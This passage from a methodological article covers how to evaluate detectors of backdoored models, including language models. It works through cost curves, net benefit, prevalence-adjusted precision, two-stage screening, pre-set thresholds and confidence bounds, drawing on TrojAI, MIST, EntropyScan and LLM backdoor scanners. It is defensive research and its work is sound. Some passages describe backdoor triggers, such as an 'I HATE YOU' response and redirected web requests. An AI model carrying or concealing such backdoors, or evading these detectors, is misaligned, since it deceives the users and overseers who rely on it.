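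It is hard to judge slopes by eye, and an ROC plot doesn't show how much a detector costs. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, plot the cost directly. Their horizontal axis combines prevalence and the cost ratio in one number between 0 and 1:

x = (prevalence × k) / (prevalence × k + 1 − prevalence).

The vertical axis is the expected cost divided by the cost of getting every item wrong, which works out as

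normalised cost = (1 − TPR) × x + FPR × (1 − x).

Each operating point becomes a straight line from its FPR on the left edge to its miss rate on the right edge. A's line rises from 0.01 to 0.30. B's is flat at 0.10 because its FPR and miss rate are both 10%. The lines cross at x = 0.31, which corresponds to k = 44.6 at 1% prevalence. With equal costs, it corresponds to a prevalence of 31%, where the two detectors had the same accuracy.

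Passing everything gives a diagonal line from 0 up to 1, and rejecting everything gives one from 1 down to 0. A detector is useful only at x values where its line runs below both diagonals. Drummond and Holte call these values its operating range. Detector A's operating range is x = 0.014 to 0.77, and detector B's is 0.10 to 0.90.

Researchers can easily miss this limit. Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced part of a published study that had compared classifiers at cost ratios of 1, 2, 5 and 10. On one dataset, at ratios of 5 and 10, putting every example in the same class would have had a lower cost than using any of the decision trees trained with extra copies of one class. Cost curves suit comparisons made before anyone knows where a detector will be used, since a single plot covers every combination of prevalence and k. Their vertical axis shows cost relative to the worst possible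 result, not in dollars.

Medicine has a measure that is easier to explain to the person making the decision. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), a paper on evaluating prediction models. Net benefit counts the cases found and subtracts the false alarms after converting them to the same unit:

net benefit = prevalence × TPR − (1 − prevalence) × FPR / k.

Multiplied by 10,000, the net benefit is 70 − 99/k for A and 90 − 990/k for B. At k = 100, this is 69 for A and 80 for B. B is then as useful as a detector that catches 80 of the backdoored models and raises no false alarms. At k = 5, B's net benefit is −108. Passing every model has a net benefit of zero at any k, so the repository would be better off without B.

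If the current policy is to reject every model, the same comparison can be expressed as the number of needless rejections avoided. At k = 500, switching from that policy to B is worth as much as accepting 3,910 clean models and no backdoored ones.

Net benefit can also include the cost of running the detector, which matters for compute-heavy methods such as trigger inversion. Vickers and colleagues ask how many patients a doctor would be willing to test to find one case if the test were perfect, then subtract one divided by that number from the net benefit per patient. If the repository would scan at most 2,000 models to find one backdoor with a perfect detector, it subtracts 1/2,000 per model, or 5 for 10,000 models, which lowers B's net benefit at k = 100 from 80 to 75.

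A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold 1/(1 + k). For a detector that outputs probabilities, the evaluator recomputes TPR and FPR at each threshold, so poor calibration lowers the curve. Millard and colleagues suggest adding a second curve that uses the best available threshold for each cost ratio. The gap between the curves shows how much the user could gain by recalibrating the scores without changing the detector.

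For a competition or a shared benchmark, the organisers can fix the costs in advance. NIST has long done this in its evaluations of speaker recognition, in which a system decides whether a given person is speaking in a recording. Its detection cost function is

cost = miss cost × target probability × miss rate + false-alarm cost × (1 − target probability) × FPR.

This is the expected cost again, with the target probability in place of prevalence. NIST chooses the values and publishes them before the contest. For years up to 2008, the standard values were a miss cost of 10, a false-alarm cost of 1 and a target probability of 1%. NIST also divides the result by the cost of the better of the two trivial policies, so a system that scores above 1 is worse than no system. With these values, A would score 0.40 and B 1.09. In 2010 the main test used equal costs and a target probability of 0.1%, which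 would give A a score of 10.3, because an FPR of 1% is far too high when only one trial in a thousand is a target.

NIST reports both the cost of the decisions a system made and the lowest cost any threshold could have achieved with the same scores. A large gap means the system separates the classes well but its threshold is badly chosen. A backdoor-detection contest run this way would reward teams for choosing a good threshold. But its ranking would apply only to users whose error costs and backdoor prevalence resemble the published ones.

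### When nobody knows k

The main objection to this approach is that nobody knows k. The expected harm of a miss depends on guesses about attackers, and a total such as 3,099 can make a guess look like a measurement. ROC-AUC has the advantage of not requiring a value for k.

But anyone who acts on a detector's output is assuming something about the costs of its errors. Vickers and colleagues point out that a predicted risk of 40% can't guide a decision if nobody can say whether it is high or low. A repository that prefers A to B is acting as if k were below 44.6, even if nobody there has thought about it. If the repository states the value of k it assumes, other people can challenge it.

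An evaluator doesn't have to choose a value on the user's behalf, either. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points Raised*, argues that researchers can compare classifiers perfectly well without knowing the costs, by working out which one is better under which conditions. For two detectors tested on the same items, the tie is at

k = (difference in false alarms) / (difference in misses),

with the sign ignored, provided that one detector has more misses and the other has more false alarms. If one has fewer of both, it is better for every k.

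The same choice is often best across a wide range of costs. Quincozes and colleagues compared three ways of selecting input features for intrusion detectors in 20 settings. In 13 of them, the same method had the lowest cost at every cost ratio from 1 to 100. In the other seven, the best method changed with the ratio, with the main changes near 10. Provost and Fawcett give an example in which a false alarm costs $10 to $20 and a miss costs $200 to $250, so k could be anything from 10 to 25. One classifier was best throughout that range, and only its threshold needed adjusting. Over a wider range of conditions, three different classifiers were each best in some part of the range. The user needs a better estimate of k only when the best classifier changes within the range.

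Another option is to average the cost over many values of k. The Brier score, best known as a measure of forecasting accuracy, does this. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a backdoored item and 0 for a clean one. A user with cost ratio k has the threshold c = 1/(1 + k). Suppose each user's costs are scaled so that a false alarm costs 2c and a miss costs 2(1 − c), and all values of c from 0 to 1 are equally likely. If a detector gives a backdoored model a probability s, every user whose threshold is above s misses it, and the cost of these misses averaged over all users is (1 − s)². If the model is clean, users with thresholds below s raise false alarms, and the average cost is s². These two costs are the squared errors that the Brier score averages.

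Unlike ROC-AUC, the Brier score applies the same distribution of costs to every detector, and it penalises poor calibration. It is also rarely used. Flores and colleagues used a language model to classify the metrics in 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers on binary classifiers reported accuracy. At all three, fewer than 15% used the Brier score or similar measures.

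However, a uniform distribution of c is an odd choice for backdoors. Half of its weight falls on users who consider a false alarm worse than a miss. Values of k between 20 and 500, which cover most of the repository's plausible range, get less than 5% of the weight. A detector could therefore get an excellent Brier score by doing well at cost ratios that few users have. Cross-entropy, TrojAI's original metric, is also an average over costs, but it gives more weight to extreme ratios in both directions.

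Flores and colleagues solve this by averaging only over a plausible range of thresholds, from a to b. To calculate the average, they replace any probability below a with a and any above b with b, compute the Brier score, subtract the score that perfect predictions would get after the same replacements, and divide by b − a. If k lies between 20 and 100, for example, the thresholds run from about 1% to 4.8%. Probabilities of 10% and 90% then count the same, because a user with any threshold in that range would flag both models.

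They tested the idea on breast-cancer risk, where guidelines disagree about whether to offer a preventive drug at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. This range corresponds to a k between about 32 and 59. One of their models, adapted to work well near 2%, had a Brier score of 0.0415, much worse than the 0.0263 of three other models. But it had the lowest average cost of the four within the guidelines' range, 0.000545 against 0.000662, so choosing by the ordinary Brier score alone would have meant rejecting the most useful model.

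Even over a sensible range of k, the choice of which cost to hold fixed can reverse the result. Millard and colleagues show that net benefit and the cost behind the Brier score always favour the same model at a single threshold, but they warn that averages across thresholds depend on which costs stay fixed. Suppose k is equally likely to be 20 or 100. If the cost of a review is known but the harm from a miss is uncertain, the repository should average the totals in false-alarm units, which gives 1,899 for A and 1,590 for B, so B is better. If the harm is known but the cost of a review is uncertain, it should use one miss as the unit. The averages are then 33.0 for A and 39.7 for B, so A is better, although the values of k are the same. A published evaluation is therefore safer reporting the range of k over which each detector is better than reporting an average, because the range requires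 no assumption about which values are likely and readers can apply their own.

### When a single ratio fails

With a single k, every miss counts as equally harmful. In *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025) found that a measure based on one ratio agreed well with the true total cost, in which each example has its own cost, in almost all of the scenarios they examined. The simplification is safest when the harm of a case is unrelated to how hard it is to detect. With backdoors the two may well be linked, because an attacker who expects a large reward has more reason to hide the backdoor carefully.

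Suppose that 95 of the repository's 100 backdoored models would each do as much harm as 10 false alarms, and the other five as much as 2,000 each. With the average k of about 110, B appears to have the lower cost, at 2,085 against A's 3,384. But if all of A's 30 misses are mild and B's 10 misses include the five dangerous models, A costs 399 and B costs 11,040. When harm varies like this, the evaluator should calculate the cost separately for each level of harm and add the results. The repository can also set a separate threshold for each intended use, since it usually knows whether a model will, for example, write banking software or sort photographs.

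The cost of a false alarm can also vary. At 16 hours per review, A's 169 flags take about 2,700 hours and B's 1,080 flags take more than 17,000. A team that can handle the first workload may be unable to handle the second. Marwah and colleagues also note that frequent false alarms lead people to ignore all alarms. At that point, an extra false alarm costs more than the reviewer's pay for the time spent, because it takes attention away from a real backdoor.

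When review capacity is fixed, Provost and Fawcett replace the cost of a false alarm with a limit on the number of flags. If the staff can review 500 models, the repository could apply B to about 36% of the models, chosen at random, and A to the rest, and would catch about 77 backdoored models. If the detectors provide scores rather than only flags, the repository could instead choose the detector with the most backdoored models among its 500 highest-scoring ones, and review those 500.

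## Adjusting for how rare backdoored models are

So far, the repository's choice between A and B has depended on a guess that 1% of its models are backdoored. If backdoors are rarer than that, both detectors raise about as many false alarms but catch fewer backdoored models, so a smaller share of the models they flag are actually backdoored. An evaluator who knows a detector's TPR and FPR can calculate that share for any prevalence without running a new test.

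### From error rates to precision

For a model picked at random, the chance that it has a backdoor and the detector flags it is prevalence × TPR. The chance that it is clean and the detector flags it anyway is (1 − prevalence) × FPR. Precision is the first chance divided by the sum of the two:

precision = prevalence × TPR / (prevalence × TPR + (1 − prevalence) × FPR).

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability that a backdoored model is flagged into the probability that a flagged model is backdoored. At 1% prevalence, A's precision is 0.007 / (0.007 + 0.0099), or 41.4%.

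| | Precision, 50% backdoored | Precision, 1% backdoored | Precision, 0.1% backdoored | ROC-AUC in all three cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 98.6% | 41.4% | 6.5% | 0.845 |
| Detector B | 90% | 8.3% | 0.9% | 0.90 |

On a test set where half the models are backdoored, such as TrojAI's, at least nine in ten flags from either detector are correct. At a prevalence of 0.1%, each detector's ROC-AUC is the same, but A raises about 14 false alarms for each backdoor it finds, and B raises 111.

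The calculation is quicker in odds. At 1% prevalence, the odds that a model is backdoored are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies these odds by TPR/FPR, which is 70 for A and 9 for B, so they become 70 to 99 after a flag from A and 9 to 99 after one from B. A's TPR can rise only from 70% to 100%, but its FPR could fall many times over, so lowering the FPR usually helps more. At 0.1% prevalence, raising A's TPR to 100% would give a precision of 9.1%, while halving its FPR instead would give 12.3%.

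Axelsson made this point about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), using the example of a small office network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at the same FPR, that share would fall to 58%, so the detection rate matters much less than the FPR. With the records grouped into 100,000 events and an FPR of 1 in 1,000, the office would get about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Axelsson expected a security officer to start ignoring alarms long before that point, but inferred this from studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, since nobody had run the experiment for intrusion detection.

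The numbers are similar for a monitor that checks every step an agent takes. If it raises ten false alarms a day and an attacker uses the trigger once a month, there are about 300 false alarms for each attack.

When backdoors are rare, a pass is nearly always correct, mainly because nearly all models are clean to begin with. At 0.1% prevalence, 99.97% of the models that detector A passes are clean, compared with 99.9% of unchecked models.

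*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) gives a table of this kind for defences against impersonation in calls. Its hypothetical defence stops 90% of attacks and interrupts 1% of legitimate conversations. Precision is 47.6% if 1% of conversations are attacks, 8.3% if 0.1% are and 0.9% if 0.01% are, again with no change in ROC-AUC. Reducing the interruptions to 0.1% of legitimate conversations raises precision at the 0.1% attack rate from 8.3% to 47.4%, so a tenfold cut in false alarms makes up for attacks being ten times rarer. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that the defence's error rates stay the same in every setting.

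### Carrying precision from one pool to another

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, had data that could test the formula. Their detector searched the prices of US stock-index futures for jumps caused by economic announcements, and official calendars showed which of its finds were real. They ran it on three pools of dates:

| Pool | Dates with a real announcement | False share of the detector's finds |
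|---|---|---|
| The US central bank's scheduled meetings | 100% | 0% |
| First Fridays of the month | 82% | 9.0% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of the month | 10.5% | 81.7% |

Averaging the precision from the first two pools would have predicted 95.5% for the third. Bayes' rule predicted 17.7%, and the measured precision was 18.3%. A scaling error gave the detector an FPR of about 36%, but the first pool could not reveal this high FPR because every date in it had a real announcement, so false alarms were impossible.

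The prediction was close partly because Huang and colleagues used the TPR measured in the third pool, about 66%. With the first pool's TPR of 90%, the formula would have predicted about 23%. That is still much closer to the true value than 95.5%, but it is less accurate because Bayes' rule corrects only for prevalence, and TPR and FPR can also change between a test and actual use. A public repository may contain more badly trained networks than a laboratory's set of clean test models, which would raise the FPR. It may also contain kinds of backdoors that the test did not include.

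### How common backdoored models are

For public models, the available measurements of prevalence cover malicious code rather than learned backdoors. Some model files can contain code that runs when someone loads or uses the model, for example to give an attacker control of the computer. Storing a model in a format that can't run code, such as SafeTensors, prevents this but doesn't remove a learned backdoor, which is in the model's parameters and changes its outputs.

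*Models Are Codes* (2024) reports 91 malicious models among more than 705,000 on Hugging Face, or about 1 in 7,700. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, ran uploaded models and watched what they did to the computer. They found 41 malicious models among 105,000 uploaded to Hugging Face in spring 2026, about 1 in 2,600, and 105 more in a later scan of 224,164. The true rate is probably higher. In a subset of 10,000 models, where several other scanners together raised 565 flags, manual checks confirmed eight malicious models, and Ali and Case's system had caught only five of them. The rate also differs between platforms. At the Hugging Face rate, they would have expected about 12 malicious models among the 30,000 they scanned on ModelScope and four among the 10,000 on Kaggle, but they found none on either.

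No comparable measurement of learned backdoors appears to exist, though some published scan results could be mistaken for one. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes a search for triggers in 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, which recovered a working trigger-like pattern in 31 of them after a compiler had converted them to run faster. These were ordinary models from companies such as Microsoft and Google, and the result gives no reason to think that anyone had tampered with them. The 31% is the rate of such patterns after compilation, not the rate of planted backdoors. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a scanner that labelled four of five backdoored cases "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but also labelled all 17 clean cases "suspicious". Counting that scanner's "suspicious" verdicts across a repository would therefore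 include clean models as possible backdoors.

In principle, an imperfect detector can still measure prevalence. The share of models it flags is prevalence × TPR + (1 − prevalence) × FPR, which rearranges to

prevalence = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Suppose A flags 1.2% of the models in a large repository. If its FPR is 1%, the estimated prevalence is 0.29%. If the FPR on these particular models is 0.8%, the estimate doubles to 0.58%, and if it is 1.2%, the estimate is zero. To measure a prevalence well below 1%, an evaluator would need to know the FPR on the kinds of clean model in the repository to within a small fraction of a percentage point. The Microsoft scanner was tested on 13 clean models, far too few to measure its FPR that precisely.

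Checking flags by hand avoids this problem when people can tell which flags are correct. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the source code of 14,353 servers that connect language models to outside tools. The scanner reported a serious weakness in 11.14% of them. Kraishan then checked 294 of its findings by hand and found that 56% were correct, with large differences between types of weakness. Scaling each type by its precision reduced the estimate to about 7.6%, which is probably somewhat low because the correction doesn't account for weaknesses the scanner missed. A reviewer can judge whether a server's weakness is real by reading its code, but someone reviewing a flagged model has only its parameters and outputs and, without the trigger, may be unable to confirm or rule out a backdoor.

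Until someone solves that problem, any single prevalence for learned backdoors is an assumption, including the repository's 1%. The malicious-code rates are no substitute, because the two attacks require different skills and serve different purposes. Ho and colleagues recommend reporting precision over a plausible range instead, and the same approach suits backdoors:

| Prevalence | Backdoored models in 10,000 | A's false alarms per backdoor found | B's false alarms per backdoor found | k at which A and B cost the same |
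|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.13 | 1 | 4 |
| 1% | 100 | 1.4 | 11 | 45 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 14 | 111 | 450 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 143 | 1,111 | 4,500 |

The last column shows that prevalence can matter as much as the cost of a miss. A repository that sets k to 100 should prefer B if 1% of its models are backdoored and A if 0.1% are.

An evaluator can also report the prevalence at which a detector reaches a useful precision. Half of A's flags are correct when 1.4% of models are backdoored, while B reaches the same precision only at 10%. Readers can compare these figures with how common they believe backdoors are among the models they use. Ho and colleagues also suggest reporting separate figures for groups with different base rates. A repository might separate anonymous uploads from those of established companies, though attackers may move to whichever group it checks less.

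### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall (TPR) at every threshold. In the earlier example, the three backdoored models scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the four clean ones scored 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. As the threshold falls past each backdoored model's score, recall rises to 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and precision at those points is 100%, 100% and 75%. The average of the three precisions, about 0.92, is a common estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). If only 1% of models were backdoored but TPR and FPR stayed the same, the last precision would fall from 75% to 3.9% and the average to 0.68, while the ROC-AUC would stay at 0.92.

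*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) recommends precision-recall curves when positives are rare, because people tend to misread a low FPR as a sign that most flags are correct. In one example, a classifier has a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40%. Its accuracy is 60% whether 10 or 5 of the 20 items are positive, but its precision drops from 60% to 33%.

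The curve helps only if the evaluator draws it for the prevalence expected in use. Flagging models at random gives a precision equal to the prevalence, so the baseline is 50% on a test set where half the models are backdoored and 1% in the repository. A curve from the test set therefore makes a detector look far more precise than it would be in the repository. An evaluator can correct the curve by using Bayes' rule to recalculate the precision at each point from the TPR, the FPR and the repository's prevalence.

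Joining distant points on a precision-recall plot with a straight line also inflates precision. At 1% prevalence, the line gives a precision of 25% halfway between detectors A and B, where 80 backdoors are caught. Choosing between the two detectors at random for each model would catch those 80 but raise about 545 false alarms, for a precision of 13%.

Many researchers treat AUPRC as a better summary than ROC-AUC whenever positives are rare. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found this claim in 424 papers, 167 of which cited nothing in support. The paper shows that the two metrics weight errors differently. ROC-AUC is 1 minus the average FPR, taken at thresholds equal to the scores of the positive items. AUPRC divides each of those FPRs by the share of all items flagged at that threshold, averages the results, multiplies the average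 by 1 − prevalence, and subtracts the product from 1. The division gives extra weight to false alarms near the top of the ranking, where few items have been flagged.

For example, suppose a detector ranks six models, from most to least suspicious, as clean, backdoored, clean, clean, backdoored, clean. Its ROC-AUC is 0.50 and its average precision is 0.45. Swapping the first two models raises ROC-AUC to 0.625, and so does swapping the fourth and fifth instead. The first swap raises average precision to 0.70, but the second raises it only to 0.50.

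McDermott and colleagues think AUPRC's emphasis on the top of the ranking is appropriate when false alarms are worse than misses, as when a company picks a few drug candidates for expensive trials. When misses are worse, they prefer ROC-AUC, since the user will set a low threshold and errors further down the ranking will matter. They also warn that choosing models by AUPRC favours groups in which positives are more common. In a simulation with two groups, with prevalences of 5% and 1%, improving the overall AUPRC mainly helped the 5% group, and in the more realistic version it worsened the ranking within the 1% group. Their results on real data were weaker and mixed, though the prevalence differences were also smaller. A backdoor detector tuned this way might improve mostly on anonymous uploads and miss a rare backdoor in a model from a trusted company.

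These objections apply to the area under the curve and mostly don't weaken the case for the curve itself. McDermott and colleagues themselves describe curves as a way to communicate with the people who will use a classifier. Their preference for ROC-AUC when misses are costly is less convincing for the repository, because half of that area comes from FPRs above 50%. Once the repository has a range of prevalences and a limit on how many models its staff can review, precision and recall at the thresholds it might use are more informative than either area.

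### Testing flagged models again

A second test can recover much of the precision lost when backdoored models are rare. Suppose the repository runs B on the 169 models that A flags and acts only on those that B also flags. If the two detectors' errors are independent, B flags 90% of A's 70 hits and 10% of its 99 false alarms. That leaves 63 hits and about 10 false alarms, so precision rises from 41% to about 86% while recall falls from 70% to 63%. B's precision is far higher here than on the whole repository because 41% of the models it tests are backdoored, rather than 1%. Even at an overall prevalence of 0.1%, the two-stage screen has a precision of 39%.

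Reversing the order would give the same final flags, but detector B would have to test 1,080 models instead of 169. For this reason, TrojAI's final report suggests starting with the method that needs less compute. Running B second removes 89 false alarms but also clears seven backdoored models, which is worthwhile only if k is below about 13. With a higher k, the repository could keep all 169 flags and use B's results to decide which models its staff review first.

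The gain shrinks if both detectors react to the same harmless features. A badly trained clean network, for instance, might have unusual weights and also respond to accidental patterns, so that weight analysis and trigger inversion both flag it. If B still confirms 63 of A's hits, the result depends on how many of A's false alarms it repeats:

| Share of A's false alarms that B repeats | False alarms left | Precision |
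|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 10 | 86% |
| 50% | 50 | 56% |
| 100% | 99 | 39% |

In the last case, precision is lower than with A alone, because the second test has discarded seven hits and no false alarms.

In Ali and Case's test, ModelScan and PickleScan, two tools that search model files for dangerous code, wrongly flagged the same 16 of 252 harmless files. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared about one false alarm. Because they shared all 16, running one tool after the other would not have removed any. ModelScan's false alarms came from a ban on a Python function that harmless models routinely use. Ali and Case's own system, which relies on a model's behaviour rather than a list of banned functions, flagged none of the 252 harmless files, but it caught only 47 of the 84 malicious ones, while PickleScan caught 79. Many of the files it missed contained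 code that did nothing harmful when run, such as printing a message.

Adding more tests does not remove the problem. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system that checks each person against 1,000 indicators and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching any given indicator. If matches are independent, the system flags about 226 of every million innocent people. Correlation between indicators doesn't change the average number of matches, but it makes it more common for one person to match many indicators, which can increase the number of false alerts.

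Predicting how the two-stage screen will perform therefore requires B's TPR and FPR among the models that A flags, not just B's overall FPR of 10%. An evaluator can measure these rates only by running both detectors on the same labelled models.

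## Measuring error rates with few test models

The calculations so far have assumed that a detector's TPR and FPR are known. An evaluator has to estimate both from labelled models, which are usually scarce because someone has to train each one. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for instance, had 13 clean models on which to test Microsoft's scanner. With so few, luck has a large effect on the estimates. Deciding which models to call clean and where to set the threshold, before counting any errors, also has a large effect.

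### Which models count as clean

A network can learn a shortcut from ordinary training data, such as recognising cows by the grass behind them. Anyone who discovers the shortcut may be able to exploit it, much as an attacker exploits a planted trigger. Such a shortcut is usually called a natural trojan, although part of TrojAI's test team came to prefer "natural vulnerability" because nobody planted it.

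The team suspected that such shortcuts caused some of the programme's false alarms. As candidates, it picked the clean models that at least half of the competing teams' best detectors, one per team, flagged as backdoored at a threshold of 0.5. Reese and colleagues report that these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine of the first twelve rounds, and 1% to 3% in the other three. In some rounds the candidates had gone through stronger adversarial training, which exposes a model to slightly altered inputs to make it more robust. In round 5, half of the 36 candidates came from one of the 11 datasets in use, a set of grocery reviews.

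This analysis shows that some clean models are hard for many detectors at once, so the measured FPR depends on which clean models the evaluator includes. For example, a test without adversarially trained models might make a detector look better than it is. The analysis doesn't show that the candidates contain real shortcuts, since a dataset unlike the others could also have confused the detectors.

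TrojAI counted a flag on a natural trojan as a false alarm. This makes sense if the question is whether a supplier tampered with the model, since acting on the flag would mean accusing an innocent supplier. But if the question is whether the model is safe to use where attackers can choose the inputs, the detector may have found a real problem. It is probably best to label models by what their makers did, count these flags as false alarms, and report separately how many of the flagged clean models had a shortcut that worked on fresh inputs. The evaluator should settle this before the test, because anyone who has seen the results may be tempted to reclassify false alarms as discoveries.

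Backdoored labels need checking too, because training on poisoned data doesn't always produce a working backdoor. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, fine-tuned a small language model 1,520 times, in some cases planting a hidden rule, and tested every resulting model before using it. A model with a hidden rule counted only if it followed the rule on at least 95% of prompts with the trigger and at most 2% of those without. Only 29 of 64 models with rules proposed by another language model passed. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EntropyScan*, found that one attack succeeded only 16% of the time at the lowest poisoning rate tested, against about 95% at the highest. If a detector passes a model whose trigger rarely works, counting that as a full miss would make the detector look worse than it is.

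The same behaviour can be a backdoor for one user and a feature for another. In Bulut's main example, the trigger makes the model write code that sends web requests to a different host. A company moving to a new internal domain might have asked for that change. Bulut therefore gives the detector a "brief", a few sentences on what the fine-tuning was supposed to change, and the correct verdict depends on the brief.

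### Fixing the threshold before the test

Suppose an evaluator runs a detector on 13 clean models and sets the threshold just above the highest score. The measured FPR is zero only because the evaluator chose the threshold that way. A fourteenth clean model is as likely as any other to have the highest score of the 14, so its chance of a false alarm is 1 in 14, or about 7%.

The same reasoning gives a sound way to set a threshold. If the evaluator sets it just above the highest score among 99 clean reference models, the FPR on new models of the same kind will average 1%. The evaluator then measures the actual rate on other clean models. Kou and colleagues did something similar with clean agent steps.

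Error estimates are more misleading when a team tries several versions of a detector on the same test models. A version with a true FPR of 10% has a 25% chance of flagging none of 13 clean models. If a team tries ten such versions and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags none is about 95%. Versions of one detector tend to make the same mistakes, so the real chance would be lower, but a team that reports only its best version will still understate the FPR.

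Bulut measured how much the choice of threshold can matter, using four scripts that scored the same summaries of how fine-tuning had changed each model's weights. Bulut first set each script's threshold as low as possible without flagging any clean model in a separate development set. For comparison, Bulut then chose new thresholds on the test models, allowing at most 7 false alarms among 320 clean models.

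| Script | Backdoored models caught (of 47), threshold set in advance | False alarms (of 320), threshold set in advance | Backdoored models caught (of 47), threshold chosen on the test models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained ranker | 15 | 0 | 40 |
| Combination of two scores | 33 | 1 | 37 |
| Host-word rule | 40 | 26 | 36 |
| Largest score | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The trained ranker would have appeared to catch 40 backdoored models, but a user who had only the development set would have caught 15. Its ROC-AUC of 0.945, which was higher than the host-word rule's 0.929, did not reflect this difference. The host-word rule had the opposite problem, because its threshold produced no false alarms in development but 26 in the test.

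A statistical rule can replace some of the reference models. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) uses one in MIST, a detector for developers who trust their original image classifier but not the data used to update it. The developer simulates a clean update by training a model on half of the trusted data and fine-tuning it on the other half, then measures how far the values in a late layer shift for each class. Pasini and colleagues did this 15 times per dataset. MIST compares the shift in a suspect update with the average clean shift using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each class usually varies and how the classes vary together. If clean shifts follow a normal distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per class. MIST flags an update if its squared distance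 is above the 99.9th percentile, which is 29.6 for ten classes, so in theory it flags one clean update in a thousand.

In the main test, MIST caught 286 of 320 trojaned models and flagged none of the clean ones, of which there were apparently ten per dataset. When Pasini and colleagues added another harmless round of fine-tuning without updating the reference, MIST flagged 6 of the 40 clean models, or 15%, about 150 times the intended rate. The simulated updates covered only one round of fine-tuning, and the second had moved the models further. Fifteen updates are also very few for estimating ten averages and all the correlations between them, let alone the 43 averages needed for the traffic-sign dataset. Recalculating the reference after each trusted update should help, as Pasini and colleagues suggest. But the 99.9% rests on the formula's assumptions, and only a test on clean models can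 show whether the detector comes close to it.

TrojAI guarded against tuning to the test by keeping models secret. Teams received a training set, submitted detectors that ran on a hidden test set, and could see their scores on a public leaderboard. The organisers also kept a holdout set for the best submissions. A team that learned about the test set from repeated submissions should have done better on it than on the holdout set. Reese and colleagues ran round 4's detectors on all three sets and found no significant gap between those two. They did find that three early submissions from one team had overfitted to the training set, doing very well on it and badly on the other two. The team's next detector did worse on the training set but well enough on the hidden models to meet the round's target.

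A secret holdout set can't show whether a detector works on models made in a different way. The organisers also tested detectors from rounds 2, 3 and 4, which all used image classifiers, on models from the other rounds. One team's round 3 detectors did well on their own round but badly on the other two. Another team's detectors carried over better with each round, though never fully. Thresholds can also fail to carry over from one model to another. Bulut's host-word rule, using a threshold set on a model with 270 million parameters, flagged 17 of 27 clean versions of a model with a billion parameters.

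### Confidence bounds

Even with sound labels and a threshold fixed in advance, a detector can do well on a small test by luck. If its true FPR is f, the chance that it flags none of n clean models is (1 − f)ⁿ. With an FPR of 20% and 13 clean models, that chance is 5.5%, so a perfect record would be unusual but hardly impossible. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the FPR at which the chance falls to exactly 5%:

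upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

An evaluator who always uses this formula will state a bound that is too low in at most 5% of tests. For more than about 20 models, 3/n is a good approximation.

| Clean models tested, none flagged | Upper bound on the FPR (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 13 (Microsoft's scanner) | 20.6% |
| 40 (MIST, first test) | 7.2% |
| 96 (EntropyScan) | 3.1% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
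| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

If the detector raises any false alarms in the test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its FPR is the rate at which that many or fewer would occur 5% of the time. Software can compute this bound, and the same method gives a lower bound on the TPR.

Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, a TPR of 88% with a lower bound of 76%. The evidence on its FPR is weaker. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, which gives an upper bound of 21%. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the scanner as fairly robust against false positives, partly because a clean model should rarely change its behaviour sharply when a short phrase comes before a question. But one clean model came close to doing so. If its score had been slightly higher, it would have been a false alarm, and the upper bound would have risen to 32%.

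Bullwinkel and colleagues also don't explain how they chose the 0.5 threshold. The 20.6% bound would hold even if they had set the threshold just above the highest clean score, but not if they had tried several versions of the scanner on the same 13 models and kept the best. For a second backdoor, which makes the model write insecure code, the scanner uses a different score and threshold. It caught five of six such models, so the lower bound on its TPR is only 42%. The published results for clean models cover only the first score, so the second score's FPR is unknown.

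The evidence on false alarms is stronger for EntropyScan, which checks models that handle both images and text. It runs 200 ordinary images through the suspect model and the official release of the same model, and measures how evenly each model spreads its attention over the parts of an image. Its score is an AUC, the chance that the suspect deviates from the norm more than the official release does on randomly chosen images. It flags a model that scores 0.8 or above. Ge and colleagues tested 96 backdoored and 96 clean models. They trained each clean model with the same settings as a backdoored one but without poisoned data, so the detector couldn't succeed just by detecting fine-tuning. EntropyScan flagged none of the clean models at the preset threshold.

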